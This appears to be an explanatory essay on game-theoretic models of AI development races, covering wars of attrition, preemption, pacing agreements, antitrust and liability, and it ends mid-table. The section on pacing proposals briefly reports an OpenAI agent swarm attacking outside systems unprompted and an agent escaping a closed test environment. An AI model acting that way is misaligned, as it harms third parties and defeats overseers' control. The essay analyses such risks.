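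Soviet planners tried to gain time through automation. Former officers described a system called Perimeter, which leaders could activate in a crisis. If its sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the military command, it would wait for a set period, which different accounts put at between about 15 minutes and an hour. It would then give officers in a bunker the authority to launch. Perimeter was reportedly meant to reassure Soviet leaders that retaliation would follow even if they died, so they would not feel pressed to launch on an ambiguous warning. Accounts differ on how automatic the system was and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. If it worked as described, it may have made waiting safer, but a mistaken signal that leaders were dead could also have helped start a war.

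Requiring a person to approve each shot does not guarantee a real check. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews made the final decision to fire in both cases, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar systems. Army investigators found that Patriot crews had a culture of trusting the system without question, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

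### Promises of human control

France, the United Kingdom and the United States said in 2022 that they would maintain human control over all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement covers conventional weapons or cyberattacks, where states are more willing to let machines act alone and where a nuclear crisis might begin.

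Rendall and colleagues acknowledge such assurances but doubt that every nuclear power would honour them. They point to the Soviet system as a precedent, and think automated decisions might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. These states also have the least time to wait for a person to decide.

An outsider would find it hard to check whether a state kept its promise. Inspectors can count missiles, but the rule for launching them may be a few lines of software. Schelling saw the same difficulty with warning systems in 1958, because it matters how long a state will wait to be sure it is under attack, and a rival cannot observe that in advance. A state could also satisfy the wording of most promises by keeping a person in the process but allowing only ten seconds to approve a launch.

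Software is also easy to change. After the Cold War, Russia and the United States stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime, but Horowitz and colleagues cite a report that either could restore its wartime targets in about 10 seconds. Schelling looked for restraints that a rival can see, such as forces unable to carry out a surprise attack. By the same logic, storing warheads away from their missiles would give a rival better evidence of restraint than a promise about who decides to launch, because reuniting them takes time, and inspectors or satellites might detect it.

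## The case that restraint is a waiting contest

Rivals in a race to build AI may all want to stop but still carry on, because each hopes another will stop first. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from remarks by two company heads at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Without one, a company that stops alone falls behind, and its rivals' work can still cause a disaster. Each company would therefore rather stop second than first, which makes the contest a war of attrition.

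### Waiting for the other side to quit

The war of attrition comes from biology. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, modelled two animals that compete for something they can't share, such as a small territory, by displaying at each other until one gives up. The winner gets a prize worth V. The contest reduces both animals' payoffs by c per unit of time, whichever one wins.

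Suppose the prize is worth 10 points and each week of waiting takes away 1 point. If every animal waited exactly three weeks, each would win half the time and gain 5 − 3 = 2 points on average. But an animal that waited a moment longer would always win and gain 7. If every animal waited eight weeks, each would lose 3 points on average, and one that left immediately would lose nothing. No fixed waiting time is stable, so the animals have to vary their waiting times unpredictably.

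In the stable pattern, an animal gains nothing by staying a little longer and nothing by leaving a little sooner. Say that its rival quits at a rate q. Staying for a short time dt costs c·dt and wins V with probability q·dt, and these balance when

q = c/V.

Here the quitting rate is 0.1 a week, so an animal has roughly a 10 percent chance of quitting in any week, however long the contest has already lasted. Since either animal may quit, the contest lasts five weeks on average. Each animal therefore loses 5 on average by waiting, and together they lose as much as the prize is worth. Each has an even chance of winning the prize of 10, so its expected gain is zero.

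Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, proves that this is the only stable strategy when the contestants can't tell themselves apart. The proof assumes that each animal decides in advance how long to stay, so it can't change its mind when its opponent starts to tire. The model fits real contests fairly well in at least one species, the Siamese fighting fish. Maynard Smith cites a study in which their contests varied greatly in length, and the eventual winner and loser behaved alike until near the end.

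Threats don't help in this game. If animals could win by announcing that they would never give up, all of them would announce it, and their rivals would learn to ignore it. A company's statement that it won't be the first to stop is hard to believe for the same reason.

A visible difference between the contestants can settle the contest without waiting. If later arrivals always give way to earlier ones, no animal gains by breaking the rule, even if the earlier arrivals are no stronger. The opposite rule would be just as stable. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) found a range of such lopsided equilibria in contests where each side knows only its own value for the prize. Developers could avoid a long wait if, for example, everyone expected the one that was behind to stop first. But each developer would prefer a rule that favoured it, and the theory doesn't predict which rule they would adopt.

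### When each side wants to move first

In a preemption game, each side wants to move first instead of second. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models the race to AGI this way, and the move in question is deploying the system. Deployment costs I. With probability π, the AGI works safely and is worth V to the player that deployed it. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each player D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

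leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

The expected cost of the disaster is the same in both lines, so leading is better than following whenever πV is greater than I.

Let π = 0.8, I = 1 and D = 20. A player then prefers leading to following when AGI is worth more than 1.25, but deployment has a negative expected value unless AGI is worth more than 6.25. If AGI is worth 4, deploying it yields −1.8, while letting the rival deploy yields −4. The paper calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region. Doubling D to 40 raises the upper threshold to 11.25 but leaves the lower one at 1.25, so a worse disaster widens the region without deterring anyone.

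A player that thinks it is more careful than its rival has another reason to hurry. If it gives the rival's AGI only a 70 percent chance of being safe, going first reduces the expected loss from disaster by 0.1 × 20 = 2. That exceeds the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even an AGI worth nothing. The paper therefore predicts that smaller disasters, which some people hope will serve as warnings, won't slow the race by themselves.

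The paper proposes two remedies. One is to guarantee the follower a share of the prize. In the example, a 44 percent share would remove the incentive to deploy before the two players together could expect to gain from deployment. The other is to make the leader post a deposit that it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be 2D, because each of the two players would lose D in a disaster. The paper concedes that nobody could post 2D if the disaster were global ruin, so full deposits are realistic only for smaller disasters.

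This argument assumes that the rival is about to deploy. If neither player deployed, each would get zero in the example, which is better than −1.8, so a player that was sure its rival would hold back would do the same, as in an assurance game. The paper makes this assumption deliberately because it is about a race that has already started, whereas the countries in the model of Abraham and colleagues can still choose whether to start one. The paper accepts that reliable monitoring could remove the pressure while the rival is far from having AGI. But it expects a sprint at the end, when a player that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system.

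### How far firms go when each sees the other stop

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, what a firm does can change what its rival does next. Each of two firms develops its technology at the same constant speed until it stops, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster can happen that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster given that none has happened yet, depends on the more advanced firm's technology. Once both firms have stopped, a disaster can no longer happen, and they keep earning from what they have built.

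Suppose one firm has stopped and the other is level with it. If the second firm continues for a moment, it raises all its future profits by some percentage but risks losing them all. It should therefore stop once the hazard rate is higher than the rate at which further development raises its profits. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, no equilibrium takes the technology past this point.

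The proof works backwards from the last firm still developing. Once that firm reaches the ceiling, it has nothing to gain by going further, so it stops. When two firms reach the ceiling together, each knows that if it stops, the other will see this, become the last one developing, and stop as well. Stopping therefore ends the danger and keeps the firm level with its rival. Going on would be worse for it even if the rival's technology never improved again, so both firms stop. The same reasoning extends to any number of firms.

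A greater danger lowers this ceiling but does not affect the decision to deploy in the preemption game. This is because a player that stops in this model leads its rival to stop too, whereas a player that waits in the preemption game lets its rival go first.

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples is a score contest, in which the firms compete for shares of a prize. With technology levels x and y, the first firm earns

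e^(βx) · e^(γx) / (e^(γx) + e^(γy)).

The first factor is the size of the prize, which grows with the firm's own technology. The rest is the firm's share of the prize, and γ controls how strongly a lead affects that share. The hazard rate starts at λ and grows exponentially at rate κ. Let β = 0.3, γ = 1, λ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4. With γ = 1, a lead of one unit gives a firm 73 percent of the prize.

When the firms are level, development raises a firm's profits at a rate of β + γ/2 = 0.8, of which 0.5 comes from taking its rival's share. The ceiling is where the hazard rate reaches 0.8, or

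0.2 · e^(0.4t) = 0.8,

which gives t = 3.5. There is also a floor, the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never developed anything. Every equilibrium takes the technology at least that far. Two firms that could agree on a common stopping point would choose an earlier one, because they can't both gain share from each other. They would stop when the hazard rate reached 0.3.

| Where development ends | Technology level | Hazard rate | Chance of disaster by then |
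|---|---|---|---|
| Best common stopping point | 1.0 | 0.30 | 22% |
| Floor | 1.9 | 0.43 | 44% |
| Ceiling | 3.5 | 0.80 | 78% |

In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh computed for these values, both firms go all the way to the ceiling. If a lead matters much more, with γ above about 1.8, one firm stops earlier and the other continues but stops before the ceiling. So perfect observation prevents an endless race, but in this example it still leaves a 78 percent chance of disaster.

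The ceiling also depends on the danger ending when development does. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Koh let the hazard rate stay at its highest level after both firms stop, as it might if the systems were dangerous to use as well as to build. A firm that stops then remains in danger, so only the added danger from further development is a reason to stop. With the score contest's values and a discount rate of 0.1, the ceiling disappears because the loss from that added danger never exceeds 0.4, while the benefit of continuing stays at 0.8 as long as the firms are level.

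### When news of a stop arrives late

Now suppose a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses business to its rival, which is still improving, and a disaster can still happen. Past the ceiling, both firms want the race to end but each wants the other to stop first, so they are in a war of attrition.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a simpler example, in which the hazard rate is constant at 1, so a disaster comes after one unit of time on average. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.25. The firm discounts the future at a rate of 0.1. Because 1 is more than 0.5, the firms are already at the ceiling when the example begins. The possible futures have the following values, in multiples of a firm's current profits per unit of time.

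| Outcome | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10 |
| Both race forever | 1.18 |
| The firm stops now and its rival never does | 0.74 |

Each firm loses about 7.5 for every unit of time that both delay stopping. When news travels fast, the advantage of stopping second is about 7.5 times the mean delay in news arriving. Under Maynard Smith's formula, c/V, each firm then stops at a rate of one divided by that mean delay, so it waits about as long as news takes to arrive. If news travels twice as fast, the advantage of stopping second is half as large and the firms wait half as long. This is only a rough calculation, because a firm in this model can't tell whether its rival has already stopped.

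Similarly, in the general case, if news travels fast enough, the hazard rate is bounded and a rival's progress continues to hurt, then the technology's expected overshoot of the ceiling is at most on the order of the mean delay. The overshoot isn't inevitable, since the simple example also has an equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately.

If news is slow enough, racing forever is also an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. In the example, this happens when the mean delay is 15 or more. A disaster comes after one unit of time on average, so with a delay of 15 the news has only a 1 in 16 chance of arriving before it. If the odds were any better, a firm would gain by stopping first, because a safe future is worth more than eight times as much as racing. Slow news is a greater problem for impatient firms. If they discounted the future at a rate of 0.5, the critical delay would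 be 3.

Racing forever can't be an equilibrium in the score contest, however slow the news is, because the hazard rate keeps rising. Eventually disaster is so close that a firm does better to stop and hope its rival finds out in time. By then, though, the firms would probably already have caused the disaster.

### Rivals that might never stop

So far each firm has known that its rival wants to stop. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival is a type that never stops. They call this type irrational, but a company that didn't believe in the danger would behave the same way.

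The results depend on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is willing to stop. In the simple example with a mean delay of 2, the formulas give three cases. If each firm puts the chance below about 9 percent, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Between 9 and 17 percent, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria. Above 17 percent, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by stopping first. Two willing firms may still race forever, but this becomes unlikely as their estimates rise. If each puts the chance at 50 percent, the probability that they race forever is at most about 4 percent.

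Faster news that a rival has stopped can make matters worse before it makes them better, because willing firms can stop in two ways. They can stop together at a time both expect, or one can stop first and the other can follow when it hears. Faster news makes stopping first more attractive, since the rival will respond sooner. But it also means a firm loses less if it breaks a plan to stop together and races on until it has confirmed that its rival stopped.

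Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If a firm stops and its rival never will, the firm loses 0.44, the difference between 1.18 and 0.74. The chance of facing such a rival is 92 percent, so the expected loss is 0.40. Stopping is worthwhile only if the expected benefit, which comes entirely from the 8 percent chance of a willing rival, is larger than this.

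| Mean delay | Benefit of stopping together instead of waiting for news | Benefit of stopping first instead of racing on | Can a willing firm stop in equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 0.46 | 0.10 | yes, if both stop together |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.29 | no |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.42 | yes, if one stops first |

As the mean delay falls, early stopping disappears at about 2.3 and returns at about 0.56. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore end restraint between very suspicious rivals, and a large one would restore it.

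In this example, only firms with almost no trust in each other face that problem. At 50 percent trust, firms will not race forever if the mean delay is below about 7. But the example assumes an extreme hazard rate of 1, which makes stopping very valuable. If the rate were 0.6, firms with a mean delay of 2 would race forever unless each put the chance of a willing rival at 38 percent or more. Restraint requires more trust when the danger is lower, because racing is then less harmful.

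### If a firm can start again

Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is permanent because a firm that stopped would have to rebuild its teams and infrastructure to restart. This assumption is more realistic for a company that closes a project than for one that pauses a training run and keeps its chips and staff.

The backward reasoning that leads both firms to stop at the ceiling fails if they can restart. It works because a firm that sees its rival stop knows that the rival has stopped for good. If the rival might resume, the firm has to judge whether the stop will last. Suppose each firm in the simple example expects the other to race whatever happens. Racing is then worth 1.18 and stopping is worth no more, so both race, even if each sees every move the other makes. Fudenberg and Koh found in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) that racing can also be an equilibrium between firms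 that observe each other's speed and can slow down and resume.

On the other hand, a firm that can restart risks less by stopping first. Suppose the mean delay is 0.05 and a firm pauses for 0.1. Its rival has an 86 percent chance of hearing about the pause before it ends. If the rival races on anyway and the firm resumes, the firm has lost about 0.055, an eighth of what it would lose by stopping permanently. A pause could therefore be worth trying even if the firm thought the rival would probably not respond.

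A low-cost pause might not convince a rival, because a firm that planned to resume could also pause. A firm could show it was serious by making it expensive to restart, for example by selling its chips, but it would then lose more if its rival kept going.

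## The case that AI companies can pace themselves

In 2026 the heads of several AI companies proposed what they call pacing, a middle course between racing and stopping in which AI capability advances no faster than safety work. The proposals don't cover how fast the systems themselves act. A company that paces keeps developing and can speed up again, so it gives up less than one that stops for good.

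Anthropic's chief executive made the fullest proposal in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that two developments had convinced him that AI companies should slow down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about these dangers from the weak models of the time. But he argued that an extra year or two to study today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

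His plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic committed to this step regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was considering slowing down, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.

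*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of AI companies signed in July, had already made a similar request. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. The signatories want the option of a slowdown but don't ask for one now, and they write that competition pressures each company and country not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms", which is a good reason to sign in an assurance game.

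OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

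Altman and Brockman argue that without shared rules, cautious companies will fall behind. They say that in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". If the pause did hurt OpenAI's competitive position, its rivals probably did not slow down too.

### The objection that pacing protects incumbents

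Critics point out that the companies asking for a slower race are leading it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In a newsletter published the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. He also rejects the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because supervisors have the threat of government penalties behind them. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, is blunter, writing that the word "frontier" in Amodei's proposal "functions like a moat".

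Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, which makes this objection a practical one. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust action may deter companies from cooperating on safety even when this would clearly benefit the public. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), he writes that the law might prevent a coordinated pause. An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, faced the same obstacle. It describes four schemes for pausing when a model shows dangerous capabilities, from a voluntary pause under public pressure to one required by law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

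The worry is reasonable, since the stock exchanges in the trading example could profit by cooperating at investors' expense. But self-interest could also be a reason to trust a company. If pacing is more profitable than racing, a company may keep pacing itself even if it isn't especially virtuous.

### When self-interested firms will pace

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh asked when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time, unlike in *Racing to Ruin*. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, so racing for two units of time adds two units of capability.

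Safety research and institutions can handle AI up to a certain level of capability, called the safety threshold. This threshold rises at a fixed speed g_s between 0 and 1. There is no danger while neither firm is above the threshold, but once the leading firm passes it, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits. In the simplest version of the model, the hazard rate above the threshold is a constant, λ.

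A firm with capability x whose rival has capability y earns profits at the rate

e^(αx − βy).

At full speed, a firm's own progress makes its profits grow at rate α, and its rival's progress reduces that growth by β. Because α is larger than β, both firms gain when both advance. They discount future profits at rate r.

Suppose both firms start exactly at the threshold. If they pace, they advance at speed g_s, stay out of danger, and see profits grow at g_s(α − β). If they race, profits grow at α − β, but the hazard reduces the value of the future in the same way as a higher discount rate. As multiples of a firm's current rate of profit, the two futures are worth

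pacing: 1 / (r − g_s(α − β))

racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ is at least (1 − g_s)(α − β), the growth the firms give up by slowing down together. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g_s)α, because its rival's progress still hurts it at the full rate. These two amounts are the cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's main result.

| Hazard rate λ | Strategies that are equilibria |
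|---|---|
| Below (1 − g_s)(α − β) | Racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g_s)α | Pacing |

With α = 2, β = 1, g_s = 1/2 and r = 3, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. If λ is 0.9, pacing is worth 0.400 and racing 0.345, so both firms prefer pacing, but racing is also an equilibrium.

If λ is 0.3, racing is worth 0.435 and both firms prefer it. This is deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma, since neither firm wants to escape the race. The public might still want them to slow down, because the firms in the model count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to others. So when the risk is low but not zero, Karpf is right that the industry won't restrain itself.

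### How the threat of racing sustains pacing

At λ = 0.9, two firms that had to choose a speed once and keep it forever would be in a prisoner's dilemma. The model's formulas give these payoffs.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 0.400, 0.400 | 0.256, 0.417 |
| A races | 0.417, 0.256 | 0.345, 0.345 |

Racing is the dominant choice here. When a firm races against a pacing rival, its growing lead outweighs the danger. The pacing firm faces the same danger without the extra growth.

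The firms can keep each other pacing with the same threat as in the first RAND model, that if either speeds up, both will race for good. A firm that speeds up then faces a racing rival immediately, so it gets 0.345 instead of 0.417 and would have done better to keep pacing. The threat is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. But it depends on each firm seeing the other's speed at once, since a delay would let a cheat build up a lead first.

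Fudenberg and Koh prove that this threat sustains permanent pacing if and only if pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as racing. No threat could do better, because a firm that races always does at least as well as it would in a mutual race. Its rival cannot exceed full speed, so the firm faces no more danger and earns at least as much. The proof also covers many other profit functions, as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff. Above that cutoff, the firms don't need the threat, because a firm that raced alone would be worse off.

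Fudenberg and Koh find that when r + λ is less than α, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing past the threshold and both earn more than they would by pacing. So even firms that cooperate successfully may choose a riskier path than the public would.

### Why slowing down alone can fail

In the middle region, a firm can't bring about mutual pacing just by pacing first. Suppose the leader is exactly at the safety threshold with λ = 0.9, and its rival is 0.1 units behind. If the leader slows to half speed while the follower races, the follower draws level after 0.2 units of time. If the follower then paces as well, the leader's payoff is 0.370, compared with 0.345 from racing. If the follower keeps racing and the leader has to resume racing, the leader's payoff is only 0.340, and it has lost its lead for a short period of safety.

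The loss is small, so the leader doesn't need much confidence in its rival. Slowing down is worth trying if the leader sees more than about a 17 percent chance that the follower will pace after catching up. This threshold rises quickly with the size of the lead, because a larger lead takes longer to close and the leader earns less in the meantime.

| Leader's profits compared with the follower's | Chance of a pacing rival that the leader needs |
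|---|---|
| 1.35 times | 17% |
| 1.8 times | 48% |
| 2.4 times | 100% |

A leader further ahead than that would race even if it were certain that its rival would pace later.

These numbers bear on the incumbent objection. When only the leader slows down, pacing doesn't protect its lead, because the follower catches up. But if both firms slowed down equally, keeping the gap the same, pacing would be worth 0.400 to the leader instead of 0.370. Slowing the follower would not improve safety in the model, since a firm below the threshold creates no danger. Whether an agreement protects incumbents therefore depends on its terms. A limit on capability, like the one OpenAI proposes, binds only the companies that reach it. A limit on every company's rate of progress would also preserve the leaders' positions.

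The model can't show whether companies want pacing for the wrong reasons, such as saving money or shutting out newcomers, because it leaves those reasons out. Development is free in the model, so firms can't save money by slowing down together, and no new firms can enter. In practice, leading companies spend enormous sums to keep up with each other, and could profit from agreeing to slow down even if AI were harmless.

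Timing is another obstacle. Firms already above the threshold have to pause until safety catches up, and disaster can still happen while they wait. With λ = 0.9, two level firms will pause only if the wait is shorter than about 0.12 units of time, roughly a ninth of the average time until a disaster. Amodei's fear that AI's progress could outrun people's ability to control it is a reason to begin pacing early, because firms that begin too late may no longer find it worthwhile.

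Firms in the middle region also need to settle on pacing instead of racing, and the obvious way is to talk to each other. They don't need a contract, but the talks themselves could expose them to the antitrust risk that Felstead describes.

### Faster safety work and more patient firms

Faster safety progress favours pacing because a firm that keeps to the threshold gives up less growth. In the example with λ = 0.9, racing is the only equilibrium if safety advances at less than 10% of full speed. Between 10% and 55%, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and above 55%, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

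Faster safety work also has an opposing effect when the hazard rises with the distance above the threshold. It keeps racing firms closer to the threshold, which makes racing less dangerous and so more attractive. Fudenberg and Koh show that the first effect is at least as strong as this one if the hazard rises linearly or levels off. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises slowly and linearly, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost full speed.

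Patience matters when the danger grows as the race goes on, because a patient firm gives more weight to the later, more dangerous years. When the hazard is constant, patience doesn't affect the cutoffs. Fudenberg and Koh calculate an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount as it is under the growing danger. In one of their examples, the effective hazard is 0.9 at a discount rate of 3. By their formula, lowering the discount rate to 2 raises the effective hazard to about 1.12, above the upper cutoff of 1.0, and racing stops being an equilibrium. At a discount rate of 7, it is about 0.47, below the lower cutoff, so pacing can't last. Investors who want quick returns therefore make pacing harder.

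The model treats safety progress as fixed, whatever the firms do. Amodei, however, argues in his essay that researchers can learn much more from today's models than from those of 2023. If safety work depends on access to advanced models, slowing capability might also slow safety somewhat. But a company that paces could move staff and computing power into safety research, which would raise g_s and make pacing easier to sustain.

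### How much risk pacing requires

The example's numbers are invented, and more familiar ones make pacing look harder. Suppose both companies' profits would grow by 20 percent a year if they raced and by 10 percent if they paced. The companies will then pace only if racing carries a hazard rate of at least 0.1 a year, or about a 10 percent chance each year that both lose everything.

Few published estimates are that high. Trent reports that Evan Hubinger, an alignment lead at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent. Spread evenly, a 10 percent chance over ten years is a hazard of about 1 percent a year. Profit alone would then justify pacing only if pacing lowered the companies' annual growth by no more than about one percentage point. Even a 50 percent chance over ten years would justify giving up only about seven points. Slowing down substantially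 would probably lower fast-growing companies' growth by more than that, so their leaders would have to care about something besides profit to do it.

In this model, the disaster must also put both companies out of business for good. Amodei's botnet might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but it would count only if it had that effect, for instance because governments shut the companies down afterwards. Accidents that cost a company money without destroying it would also discourage racing, but the model leaves them out.

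Firms in the model also know the hazard and agree about it. If one firm thinks λ is 0.9 and the other thinks it is 0.3, the second prefers racing to pacing and will race. If the firms are level, the first then has no better option than to race too, because slowing down would not remove the danger. One sceptic is enough to end the arrangement, and a sceptic is more likely when there are more companies. If each company has an independent 90 percent chance of being willing to pace, the chance that all of them are willing is 81 percent with two companies but only 59 percent with five.

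Companies also need to be able to measure safety. Suppose two firms with λ = 0.9 misjudge the threshold and pace slightly above it. They face the full hazard while growing at half speed, which is worth 0.294, less than the 0.345 from racing. The penalty is this large because the hazard jumps at the threshold. If it rose gradually, a small mistake would do little harm. OpenAI's proposal includes a measure of capability, which other researchers dispute, but companies would also need to agree on how much capability their safeguards can handle. Altman and Brockman suggest tying the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do.

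### A rival outside the agreement

A company or country that never joins could undo the agreement by racing past those that do. Some writers doubt this is an immediate problem for the United States. *America First* argues that only one country can currently produce a frontier model and asks whether the United States could pace alone. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests it may be good to start with domestic regulation, though the group's longer plan puts international coordination first.

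The model gives a rough idea of how long that could work. Suppose the outsider starts half a year behind and moves at full speed, while the leaders slow to the speed of safety work, which is half as fast. The outsider then gains half a year's progress on them every year, so it catches up after one year. By then the leaders are half a year behind where racing would have put them. This delay equals the lead they started with, whatever the speed of safety work. Companies that pace without the outsider would therefore need to start with a lead of a year or two to get the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

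## What speed wins and who pays for fast mistakes

Whether a firm slows down depends on what it gains from speed and how much of the harm from its mistakes it bears. In the first section's model, all of that harm came as a shared disaster. But when a firm lets an AI executor sign contracts or change software without approval, speed means how fast its systems act, and most mistakes hurt mainly the firm, its customers or bystanders.

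### Private losses and liability

Suppose that skipping the check gives a contractor an extra chance e of making a costly mistake, and that the contractor itself loses L when this happens. (In this section, e is an error probability, not enmity.) The gain from going fast then falls from g to

g − e·L.

The reduction is the same whatever the rival does, because the firm bears the losses from its own mistakes. But if the disaster is shared, a firm whose rival is already fast saves only (p2 − p1)·D by slowing down.

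With g = 4 and e = 2 percent, the expected loss equals the speed gain when L is 200. When L is higher, going slow is the dominant choice even if there is no shared disaster. These are the payoffs with L = 250.

| | B slow | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A slow | 5, 5 | 1, 4 |
| A fast | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If firm A checks and B doesn't, A gets only 1, but it would get 0 if it stopped checking too. A therefore doesn't need to trust, watch or threaten B.

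Private and shared losses also add up. In the first section, a shared disaster with D = 20 left the contractors in a prisoner's dilemma. Adding a private loss of 100 for each would put them at the threshold of an assurance game, and if the private loss were above 150, going slow would be dominant.

A loss of 200 is twenty times the prize for a single contest. But if the contractors compete for 10 every week, each earns 5 a week when both check, so 200 is forty weeks' income. One terrible contract could cost that much. In the race to build new AI systems, the prize may be most of what a company will ever earn, and the company can't lose twenty times that amount. If L can't exceed the prize of 10, going fast remains tempting unless e is above 40 percent.

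Harm to outsiders has no such effect on a firm that cares only about its own profit. Suppose a mistake costs the firm 20 and other people 280. The firm's expected loss is only 0.4, so it skips the check and gains 3.6. But the expected harm to everyone is 6, and the speed gain comes entirely from its rival. Liability law can add the harm to outsiders to L by making the firm pay for it. If the firm had to pay about 64 percent of that harm, L would reach 200, the point at which skipping the check gains the firm nothing.

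But a firm can't pay more than it has. If its assets are 50, its expected loss is at most 1, however large the damages a court awards, and it pays nothing if nobody can trace the harm to its system.

More reliable AI also weakens a firm's private incentive to check. If e fell from 2 to 0.5 percent, L would have to be 800 for the firm to keep the check. Dropping it might then be sensible, unless the firm also trusted its executor with bigger decisions, which would make each mistake more harmful.

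### Releasing a new system early

Liability also affects the race to build AI by changing how soon a developer releases a new system. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) modelled two developers over two periods. Each can release its system in the first period, or test it then and decide in the second whether to release it.

A system is unsafe with probability λ. A safe system earns a firm 1 per period if the firm has no competitors. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe as soon as the firm releases it. The catastrophe costs society H in total, of which the firm pays L. The firm can then withdraw the system, so the harm lasts only one period. A test detects an unsafe system with probability β and never flags a safe one.

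If both firms release at once, they split the market, and each gets half the profit or liability it would have had alone. If only one releases early and its system is safe, it keeps a share k of the market, more than half, after the other firm enters. Choi and colleagues attribute this advantage to user data, AI that helps to build its successor, and customers' switching costs. The model also includes a correlation, ρ, between the two firms' risks, which is 0 if the risks are independent and 1 if the systems are either both safe or both unsafe, as they might be if both firms adapted the same underlying model.

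If the test is perfect, waiting reveals as much as releasing does, without the catastrophe. A firm that releases early and alone expects a first-period profit of (1 − λ) − λL. When this is negative, the two firms together earn most by waiting. But releasing first also wins market share later, if both systems turn out to be safe. With a weight of δ on the second period, this is worth

δ · Pr(both safe) · (k − 1/2).

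Let λ = 0.2, ρ = 0.5, k = 0.75 and δ = 1. The chance that both systems are safe is 72 percent, so releasing first is worth 0.18 in the second period. With L = 5, the formulas give these payoffs over both periods.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0.44, 0.44 | 0.26, 0.42 |
| A releases | 0.42, 0.26 | 0.34, 0.34 |

A firm that releases early alone has an expected first-period loss of 0.2, which is more than the 0.18 it gains later. If its rival also releases, the two split the market and the firm's expected loss falls to 0.1, so releasing is worthwhile. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both firms wait and one in which both release. Choi and colleagues describe the second as a race to the bottom driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out. It is the bad outcome of an assurance game, and a firm waits only if it thinks there is less than a 20 percent chance that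 its rival will release.

Higher liability takes the firms through the same games as a larger disaster did in the first section.

| Liability L | What happens in the first period |
|---|---|
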